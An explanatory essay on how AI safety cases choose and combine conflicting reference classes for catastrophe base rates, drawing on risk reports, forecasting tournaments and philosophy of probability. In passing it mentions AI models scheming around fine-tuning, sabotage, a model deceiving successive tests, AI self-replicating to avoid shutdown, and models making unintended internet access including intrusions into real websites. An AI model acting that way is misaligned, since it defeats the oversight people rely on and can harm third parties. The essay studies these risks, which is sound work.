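# Combining Conflicting Reference Classes in AI Safety Cases

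## What is a safety case, and where does it need a base rate?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving write them before large decisions, such as whether to build a plant or put a vehicle on the road. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been trying to write them for the most capable AI models. Many of these arguments depend on the probability that the system will cause a disaster. If that kind of harm has seldom or never occurred, the system's own record isn't enough to estimate the probability, so analysts look at how often something similar has happened elsewhere. Different choices of "something similar" can give estimates thousands of times apart. The problem of conflicting reference classes is how to choose among those estimates or combine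 them.

### The parts of a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. At that time, energy, petrochemical and transport companies mostly showed that a design was safe by showing that it followed the rules for such designs. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the move to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case requires the developer to do this and explain why the system is safe enough, and the system is considered unsafe until that explanation is convincing.

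The conclusion of the argument is the top-level claim, for instance that the risk of catastrophe is below the safety limit, the highest probability of harm that the decision-maker will accept. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit for an AI system: the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay under 1 in 10 million a year. The top-level claim rests on sub-claims that together make it true, and these rest on evidence such as test results and expert reports. The document also states its scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The developer writes the document, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

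In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published an example for AI, a safety case template for cyberattack risk. Its top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it: the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and it creates no risk of novel attacks. Some lower-level claims are almost trivial to settle. For example, the test log shows whether the model scored above an apprentice-level baseline on a set of hacking tasks. Others are forecasts, such as the claim that the developer will take the model offline within a day if the top-level claim turns out to be false. Nobody can settle that in advance, because it depends on what executives do when a shutdown costs them money. Base rates are useful for these forecasts.

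### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases considered similar enough to a new case to predict its outcome. The base rate is how often that outcome occurred in the class. Suppose a 19-year-old who has never owned a car asks for an insurance quote. The insurer has no driving record for this customer, so it looks up drivers under 25 and finds that, say, 10% made a claim last year. But the customer also lives in a village and drives a small car, and only 3% of village drivers with small cars made a claim. The customer belongs to both classes, and the definition of a reference class doesn't determine which rate the insurer should use.

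An insurer can resolve this difficulty with more data. It can count past claims by young village drivers with small cars, set a price, and find out the next year how accurate the price was. Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no such records because the outcome has not occurred. The systems also change every few months, and every candidate reference class relies on an analogy with something else.

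### Where the base rate enters

The most direct place for a base rate is at the top of the argument, as a prior for the top-level claim. A prior is the probability that an analyst assigns before looking at the evidence about this particular system, and Bayes' theorem fixes how far the evidence should then move it. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

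The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the harm is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the harm is not. Suppose a developer starts from a base rate of 1 in 100 for catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. The model then passes tests that a dangerous model would pass one time in twenty and a safe model would always pass. The odds fall to 1 to 1,980, a probability of about 1 in 2,000. A second developer who starts from 1 in 10 and gets the same test results ends at odds of 1 to 180. Both use the same likelihood ratio, so the elevenfold difference in their final odds comes entirely from their base rates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, regard Bayesian updating as the natural framework for AI risk, with expert judgment as the prior and each new model evaluation as data.

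Further down, a base rate can supply the frequency of an initiating event, the event that starts a chain leading to harm. Nuclear engineers routinely do this with event trees, which begin with an event such as a broken coolant pipe and branch at each safety system that may work or fail. They estimate the numbers from historical data, component tests and expert judgment. If such pipes broke once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling failed once in 100 attempts (made-up figures), the tree would give a damaged core once in 100,000 reactor-years, and doubling the frequency of pipe breaks would double that rate.

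Touzet and colleagues draw a similar tree for AI. It starts with the release of a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes, then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defenses detect the attack, and whether critical infrastructure goes down. The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor, but a nuclear engineer can base the first number on decades of data on pipes, while the AI analyst has little history of any kind and mostly has to ask experts.

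A base rate can also serve as a check on an estimate built up from parts. For example, a developer might multiply five conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and arrive at 1 in 100,000, while the closest class of past cases shows harm in 1 case out of 1,000. The new system may be a hundred times safer than its relatives, but the gap needs an explanation. A common one is that the analyst treated the conditions as independent when they are not. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing attempts against an AI filter, where an attacker uses the first hundred failures to design attempt number 101. A model that treats the attempts as independent will therefore understate the chance of an eventual breach. For comparison, they suggest using incident records, expert forecasts and "uplift" studies, which measure how much help attackers get from AI.

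Some safety engineering does without base rates. Nuclear regulators also demand a deterministic analysis, in which the engineer assumes that a pipe has broken and that the worst single failure of a safety system has occurred, then shows that the core survives. How often pipes break does not affect the result. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarine hulls stay watertight, goes further and keeps probabilistic risk assessments out of certification because it considers them unverifiable. Touzet and colleagues would like AI to have guarantees of this type for the worst harms. They concede that present models are an obstacle, since developers produce them by optimization over data and have no blueprint from which to prove much about them. So an AI developer who wants to claim that a catastrophe is improbable needs some other basis for the claim.

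### How AI safety cases handle numbers

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in the cyber template described above. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building a safety argument and judging how much confidence it deserves.

Confidence in this sense is easy to confuse with the risk itself. Barrett and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun come true 19 times out of 20. This 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is. Similarly, a developer may claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 and have 95% confidence in the argument for that claim. That leaves a 1-in-20 chance that the argument is unsound, which is fifty times the claimed limit on the risk. If the argument is unsound, the risk may still be low, but the safety case no longer gives any reason to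 think so.

The worked part of the study concerns one small fragment of the template: the claim that developers need at most seven days to detect a novel type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three sub-claims with their evidence hold it up, along with four side-claims that justify the steps of the reasoning. For the sake of illustration, the study gives the three sub-claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying all seven numbers, which assumes that the parts are independent, yields a confidence of 0.2 in the fragment. A more cautious rule adds up the doubts (one minus each probability) and subtracts the total from one. Here the doubts add up to more than one, so the rule gives zero. (The study lists independence as an assumption of both rules. The sum of doubts is in fact a valid lower bound without it.)

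They then turned the calculation around and asked how sure one must be of each part to be 95% sure of the whole. With seven equally certain parts, the product rule requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

and the sum of doubts requires

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Either way, every component needs about 99.3% confidence, and this fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be that confident in a claim about the future. They add that the result applies to arguments in which every part must hold. An argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim would need less confidence in each line.

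To get probabilities for the forecasts, the team adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise. The experts were fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with assigned roles such as futurist or macroeconomist. On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. The panel then estimated probabilities for eight doubts about the cyber case. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the possibility that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning.

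Ten repeat runs agreed closely, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points. This is good evidence of reproducibility, which was one of the aims, but weak evidence of accuracy, since fifty copies of one model can consistently repeat the same mistake. The prompts also asked for a probability without asking for a reference class, so any base rate behind an answer stays hidden and a critic has nothing specific to dispute. Newer and much stronger models might forecast better but would not solve this problem.

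One part of the case could not be quantified at all. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for any doubt that remains at the end, and one remaining doubt was about attacks of a kind that nobody has seen. An assessor can hardly estimate how often such attacks will happen or how severe they will be. Goemans and colleagues had proposed monitoring after release as the remedy, but then somebody has to estimate how well the monitoring catches attacks that nobody can describe beforehand. Barrett and colleagues conclude that numerical confidence is hard to obtain, but that trying to obtain it still improves a safety case by exposing the weak spots. That seems right, but it still leaves a decision-maker without a usable probability.

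In December 2025 Touzet and colleagues, again including Barrett, proposed doing the numerical work outside the safety case, in a risk model. Their risk models consist of scenarios that lead step by step from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of each scenario's likelihood and severity. The developer then uses the results as evidence in the safety case, for example to support the claim that the company has identified and estimated all key hazards. One reason for keeping the two separate is that someone writing a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that makes the claim credible, and doesn't need to map every route to harm. Another is that safety case writers tend to replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can, which introduces an approximation.

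Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom Touzet and colleagues cite at length, raises the objection most relevant to base rates. She warns that people who set out to prove a system safe collect the evidence in favor and overlook the rest. Someone who needs a risk to come out below a limit, and who can choose among several reference classes, has an incentive to choose one that gives a low estimate. A separate risk model does not solve this problem, because its author also has to choose a class, but it does let a reviewer find the choice.

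Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, make a more basic criticism. They argue that the AI literature uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the practice behind it. Aerospace engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired, whereas most AI safety cases defend a finished model at release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout, and that a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. They also criticize the cyber template for resting its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues did their calculations on that same branch, so its structure may have caused some of the problems with the numbers.

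Feakins and colleagues observe that the vast majority of AI safety case analyses are qualitative, regard this as an accepted method in both fields, and expect many quantitative techniques from safety engineering to work poorly for AI. They also note a problem with the usual definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, its severity seems infinite, so the risk does too, however small the probability. To avoid this problem, they use the British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. An engineer applying this rule doesn't need an exact figure for the risk but still needs its order of magnitude, because the safety gained from a measure depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

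### The risk reports of 2026

The reports that the AI company Anthropic publishes about its own models show how a leading developer argues in practice. The series began in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that misaligned actions by deployed models contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible." (A misaligned model acts in ways its developers would reject.)

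Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats. The company rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low but not negligible, and gave the same rating to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The summary of findings gives no probabilities for these ratings and no base rate. In a footnote, Anthropic writes that it gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, but it doesn't state there what that likelihood is. A 50% increase would add 1 in 200,000 if the likelihood is 1 in 100,000, and 1 in 20 if it is 1 in 10.

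Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a more formal argument about misalignment. In the passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides the risk into several kinds and treats each as the product of its probability of occurrence, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. A base rate would fit naturally into the first factor, but Anthropic describes the factors in words instead of numbers. According to a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic …*, the probability is high and the expected harm low for misalignment that the company has already seen in its models. For severe, so far unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of situations, the probability is very low and the unprevented fraction "somewhat low." These descriptions are too imprecise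 to show whether the product is under 1 in 1,000.

The overall rating has the same weakness. The company's argument implied that the risk was very low, but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives recent cybersecurity incidents as the company's reason for the higher rating. Choosing a higher rating when in doubt is sensible, but the step from "very low" to "low" could be a factor of two or a factor of a hundred, and a decision-maker with a numerical limit would need to know which.

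Neither the February summary nor the August argument states a base rate, let alone a way of combining several. The August argument does use a reference class, though. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in the new models because Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways, would have noticed such misalignment in them, and did not see any. The reference class is earlier Anthropic models, and the number found to be misaligned in this way is zero. Suppose there were ten earlier models (the number is only for illustration). Even if one in four such models were badly misaligned, a group of ten would still include no misaligned models about 6% of the time. A record that short cannot by itself show that the probability is anywhere near as low as 1 in 1,000.

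The zero count is also only as reliable as the methods used to detect failures. thezvi objects that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three intrusions into real websites, and that Anthropic found out only in a later review. Outside reviewers have had limited means of testing the zero count. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), done for the model evaluator METR, assessed the August argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the document. If the argument stated its reference class, listed the members and gave the number of failures among them, reviewers in that position would have something to check.

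### The four-class example

An invented example, with the same numbers throughout, shows what each method of combining classes does. A developer wants to deploy an AI system, and the decision-maker has set a safety limit of 1 in 1,000 for the probability that the deployment leads to a catastrophe. Analysts have proposed four reference classes, and each base rate is used directly as an estimate of that probability. The letters that label the classes do not refer to real technologies, and the figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

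| Reference class | Base rate | As a decimal | Compared with the limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 100 times below |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10 times below |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | exactly at the limit |
| D | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 100 times above |

The system is the same in every row, but whether it meets the limit depends on the reference class. With class A, the developer can claim a hundredfold margin of safety. With class C, the system just passes, with no margin, and with class D, nobody should deploy it. The rates from A and D differ by a factor of 10,000, which is large but not absurd, given that published base rates for AI catastrophe also differ by factors of thousands.

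The choice of reference class affects the decision only when the limit lies between the lowest base rate and the highest, as 1 in 1,000 does. If the limit were 1 in 10 million, the figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, all four base rates would be too high (supposing that the harm and the period matched), and the analysts' disagreement would not change the decision. It would not change the decision at a limit of 1 in 5 either, because all four base rates would be low enough.

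## How far apart are the reference classes proposed for AI catastrophe?

The base rates from the four classes in the invented example differ by a factor of up to 10,000, and those from classes people have actually proposed differ by almost as much. The fullest published comparison is Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which covers the arrival of superhuman AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that outperforms people at most intellectual work. The essay won a second prize in the AI Worldviews Contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Freitas-Groff calls it a rough, non-academic exercise, and some of the numbers don't add up, but it shows where each base rate comes from.

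### The classes and their rates

Freitas-Groff collected two kinds of figure: how often something comparable to human extinction happened in a class, and what share of the available resources the newcomer ended up controlling. These are the extinction figures for the first fifty years, as the essay gives them:

| Reference class | What stands in for human extinction | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
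|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Extinction from bioweapons, asteroids, supernovas and the like | about 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% |
| Current AI systems | Deaths in AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0 | 0.104% | 0.072% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, or deaths from them | 1 in 4.8 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Past inventions | Extinction caused by an invention that looked threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
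| Newly dominant species | Other species dying out after a more capable one arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The averages run from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 15, a factor of roughly 1,200. Some ranges within a single class are much wider.

For the known threats, Freitas-Groff mostly took yearly probabilities from earlier research and multiplied them by fifty. The highest probability is for bioterrorism. Researchers assumed that deaths per attack follow a power law, in which larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate, and extended the curve to an attack that kills everyone. That gives 1.12 in 100,000 a year, or 0.056% over fifty years. Freitas-Groff expects the known threats to give too low a figure for AI, because asteroids and supernovas don't pursue goals, and killing everyone by accident is hard. The average risk per event, such as one biological attack, is 0.12%, more than twenty times the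 average for a fifty-year period, in which the event may not happen.

The class of past inventions has a problem that the first section described for Anthropic's earlier models: the number of failures is zero. Freitas-Groff listed inventions that an observer at the time might have expected to end humanity, none of which did, and applied a standard rule for estimating a rate from few cases, the Jeffreys prior. It adds half a success and half a failure to the record, so that with no extinctions among *n* inventions

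estimated rate = 0.5 / (n + 1)

The lowest figure in the table, 0.61%, comes from counting 81 inventions separately. Grouping them into nine broad categories raises the figure to 5%. Because the count of catastrophes is zero, the estimate depends entirely on the prior and on how finely the analyst divides the past. Freitas-Groff thinks even the central estimates are too high because they ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

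For current AI systems, Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical distributions to the deaths recorded in an AI incident database that goes back to 1982, then used them to estimate the chance of eight billion deaths in a given year. A normal distribution gives zero, while a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare and enormous events, gives up to about 1 in 10,000. None of the distributions passes a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considers the class uninformative about extinction.

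The product figures depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The highest, 58.5%, is the share of car models that manufacturers recall for any reason within fifty years of production. The lowest is the chance that someone dies from recalled meat, assuming such meat carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly three billion, even though they come from the same reference class.

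Freitas-Groff used a sixth class, states and corporations, only for control of resources. The idea is that an organization combines many minds and so is already a kind of superhuman intelligence. Measures such as government spending as a share of GDP and corporate assets as a share of all assets give 4.7% to 50% over fifty years. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff puts AI's expected share of the resources humans now hold at 5% to 60%, far above the figures for extinction. A developer whose top-level claim covers loss of control as well as mass death therefore can't rely on extinction rates alone.

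### One line worked in full

The species class has the highest average and gets the most weight.

About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans reached them, between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE. If humanity is now in the position of a randomly chosen megafauna species, and AI is in the position of the humans, then humanity's chance of extinction is about 50%.

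But humans may be an unusual case. There are eight living species of great ape, all of them intelligent by animal standards, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average for a newly arrived great ape is therefore

(50% + 7 × 0%) / 8 = 6.25%

If the class is all primates, of which there are about 450 species, the same fossils give 0.11%.

The last step is to decide how fast AI acts. Humans took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, so if AI moves at the pace of a biological species, the estimate for its first fifty years is close to zero. If the amount of computation matters instead, AI could fit the equivalent of those thousands of years into fifty, and the estimate stays at 6.25%. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both assumptions.

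So one fact about extinct animals can support estimates of 50%, 6.25%, 0.11% or nearly zero. The division by eight is the most questionable step. It makes sense if nobody knows which ape the new AI will resemble, but the one ape that caused mass extinctions is also the most intelligent, and superhuman AI is by definition more intelligent still. Freitas-Groff concedes that this could make the danger larger than the human record suggests. The human record also varies by region. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had longer to adapt. Someone who expects AI capabilities to jump would therefore choose the higher range over the lower one, which fits gradual progress.

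### The weights and the errors

Freitas-Groff followed three principles in weighting the estimates:

- Give everything equal weight unless there is a reason not to.
- Reduce the weight of entries that are largely redundant, such as two routes to the same estimate.
- Occasionally depart from equal weights when the intuitive case for a class is strong enough.

Under the last principle, the species class received the most weight, followed by the known threats, with far less for the rest. These two classes have the highest and lowest averages in the table, so the overall figure depends heavily on how an analyst divides the weight between them, which is a matter of judgment. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this and invites readers to change the weights in the spreadsheet.

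Overall, the prior for human extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and averages 0.03% or 4% depending on the kind of mean. Freitas-Groff concludes that history is compatible with a single-digit or low double-digit percentage risk, and that a much higher estimate has to rely on the megafauna reference class.

Several of the figures behind this can't be right. For AI's share of the economy after fifty years, one of the measures of control, the essay gives a minimum of 34.3% and a weighted average of 30.5%, but a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. The minimum is also wrong, since the lowest of the seven estimates listed is 52.2%. In the class of current AI systems, the geometric mean (0.139%) is higher than the maximum (0.104%) because the maximum is the ten-year figure, which becomes about 0.52% when scaled to fifty years. The fifty-year average for the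 species class is 6.7% in the summary but 8.2% in the detailed section.

The summary also describes the range as the risk of extinction "by 2070", but the method counts fifty years from the arrival of superhuman AGI, which had not happened by 2023. To get the risk by a calendar date, one has to multiply by the chance that such a system exists early enough.

The arithmetic errors change individual numbers by a factor of about five at most, while the classes differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that the classes are far apart but poor evidence for any particular figure, so a safety case that quoted "4%" from it would overstate that number's precision.

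### Forecasters are far apart too

Experienced forecasters, who can weigh all of these analogies at once, also disagree. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions about world events, and 89 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the median probability given to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.13% among the superforecasters and 12% among the experts.

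In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI, to find out why they disagreed so strongly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The skeptics' median was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap had shrunk from 250-fold to about 170-fold. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, not to the other side's arguments.

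The institute picked participants because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped find the concerned ones. These two numbers therefore don't measure how much experts in general disagree. The study is more useful as evidence about the causes of disagreement.

Ignorance of the other side's case probably did not cause the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Their expectations for the next few years also did not differ much. The researchers looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could replicate by itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close about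 5% of the gap between the groups.

Expectations about the long run mattered more. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a severe drop in well-being, the concerned group estimated a 35% chance this century and the skeptics 7.6%, a less than fivefold difference. Over the next thousand years, the estimates were 40% and 30%. Most of the 170-fold gap is therefore specific to one narrow outcome and one deadline. A reference class for "catastrophe" that doesn't specify both could make two people appear to disagree far more or far less than they do.

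Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the disagreement went beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, which is Freitas-Groff's species class. To some extent, the forecasters reproduced the conflict between reference classes. Averaging their forecasts would indirectly combine the same analogies, with unstated weights.

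### What the newer panels add

All of this comes from 2022 and 2023, before most of the progress that safety cases now have to deal with. The institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, whom it surveys every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who introduce the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, want precise forecasts that events can prove wrong, which public debates about AI rarely produce.

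The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a question that comes close to having panelists weight reference classes directly. Panelists estimated how likely AI is to reach each level by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society. In the spring of 2026, experts gave an average of 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the average expected level had gone up, and by more for superforecasters than for experts. Spreading probability across the levels is a sensible way to treat several analogies, since nobody has to settle on one. But the scale measures how large the impact is, not how harmful, so the 11% is not a probability of disaster.

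The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, did include questions about disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%. The threshold is the same as in 2022, but each new figure assumes a particular pace of progress, so comparing the two surveys doesn't reveal a trend. One panel's median can change by a factor of five to twelve depending on the scenario, even without any dispute about analogies. Because these figures are medians, they don't measure how far apart the panelists are.

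*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists familiar weaknesses of surveys like these: sensitivity to question wording, bias in who takes part, and anchoring on numbers that people have already seen. Asking the same people repeatedly helps to separate real changes of mind from noise, but it can't correct a bias that the panelists share.

### The objection that no reference class exists

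The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these numbers should inform public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only with past cases, a theory, or a personal track record. They believe all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a reference class is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced the past events and the one that will produce the new event. Coin tosses are at the most similar end of the scale. Car accidents are close to that end, and an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% or so with the choice of data. Political events are further away, and AI extinction is so much further that they call it "an event like no other", although they concede that the difference is one of degree.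 They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed catastrophes. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory for AI catastrophe, because the unknowns concern technology and government.

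Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether track records can identify the better of two imaginary forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event, and the other does too but never gives a forecast below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. The number is this large partly because the two answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events. If both forecast the same rare events, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand forecasts would be enough. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about AI catastrophes, so track records still can't show who forecasts them better.

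Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who first studied superforecasters and a co-author of the institute's work, takes the opposite view, that unusual events can still be placed in reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him on the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but an exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than a Greek exit would have been.

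Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Freitas-Groff's exercise has an important gap. Every reference class in it assumes that superhuman AI will arrive, so none helps estimate whether it will. But the objection seems too strong when applied to loss of control. How often more capable newcomers have displaced incumbents is at least weak evidence about that risk, and people who accept the species analogy can reasonably object to ignoring it.

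The objection also has less force for many claims in a safety case than for extinction. For instance, product recalls and software incidents are fairly similar to the case of a company having to take a model offline within a week. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts may be useful to companies, and Narayanan co-authored the 2025 panel paper, which collects forecasts that events can prove wrong. Their main concern is legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a guess doesn't qualify. This concern applies to a regulator who uses a base rate to approve or block a model. But a regulator who rejects every base rate still has to approve or block the model, and either choice implies some view of whether the risk is acceptable.

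### Reference class tennis

Other critics accept that reference classes exist but object that there are too many of them. One side cites the extinction of the mammoths, the other cites the inventions that were supposed to end the world and didn't, and neither has a rule for deciding which class to use. Critics call this "reference class tennis". They say people end up picking the class that fits what they already believed, so the discussion again depends on intuition. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complains that people cite the "outside view" (a forecast from past cases) to end a conversation.

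Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but not very damaging, for three reasons. Even when there are many classes, some are more plausible than others. The spread of the rates still indicates a reasonable range. Listing the classes also shows which ones someone must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The last reason seems the strongest, particularly for safety cases, where the developer has a motive to prefer low rates. The second is weaker, since a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 would rule out very little that anyone in the debate believes.

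Freitas-Groff also answers Yudkowsky that a base rate should begin the conversation, and suggests updating from it by asking what odds the other arguments imply. Suppose the analysts in the four-class example treat their rates as starting points and update them with Bayes' theorem. An analyst who starts from class D has odds of catastrophe of 1 to 9 and needs odds of 1 to 999 to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, which takes evidence 111 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. An analyst who starts from class A is already below the limit, and would need evidence about 100 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one before objecting to deployment.

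Passing the test from the first section lowers the estimate of the analyst who began with D to about 1 in 180, which is still too high. Passing a second such test, with errors independent of the first, lowers it to 1 in 3,600, and all four analysts can then agree to deploy despite their different starting points.

This only works if they agree on what the tests mean. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics and the concerned group mostly differed on which questions were most informative. The skeptics wanted to see demonstrations of AI seeking power or the development of lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Someone who starts from D may also suspect that a model clever enough to deceive one test will deceive the next. Passing the second test then adds no evidence, and the estimate stays at 1 in 180.

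## Can the best class be picked and the rest dropped?

If the analysts can't agree on what the tests mean, they have only their starting points, which depend on the reference class. The simplest solution would be a rule for picking the right class and dropping the others. Philosophers have looked for such a rule since the nineteenth century, and climate scientists recently had to decide whether to drop some of their newest models.

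### The search for a rule

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, whose statistics can conflict. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, and an English person with tuberculosis could not tell from them whether to go.

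In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well when one class lies inside another. An insurer with good figures for drivers under 25 should prefer them to the figures for all drivers. But the classes of English people and tuberculosis patients only overlap. The narrower class is English people with tuberculosis, and if nobody has reliable statistics for them, Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which of the two larger classes to use.

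Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a puzzle of this kind. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 of them pay. Ten of the thousand are former boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if he counts as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (These exact numbers happen to settle the matter. If Alfred hadn't paid, nine other scouts and two other Canadians would have, making 11 payers instead of 10. With 11 payers in the crowd, the puzzle stands.)

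Superhuman AI is in Alfred's position. It would be both a new invention and a newcomer more capable than the incumbents, and nothing in history belongs to both classes. Narrowing a class also leaves fewer cases to learn from. Earlier models from the same developer are a much narrower class than "past inventions", but there are only a handful of them.

In 1977, the philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested a stricter standard, under which a class is acceptable only if no further division would change the rate. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can verify this with finite data, because the standard covers every possible division.

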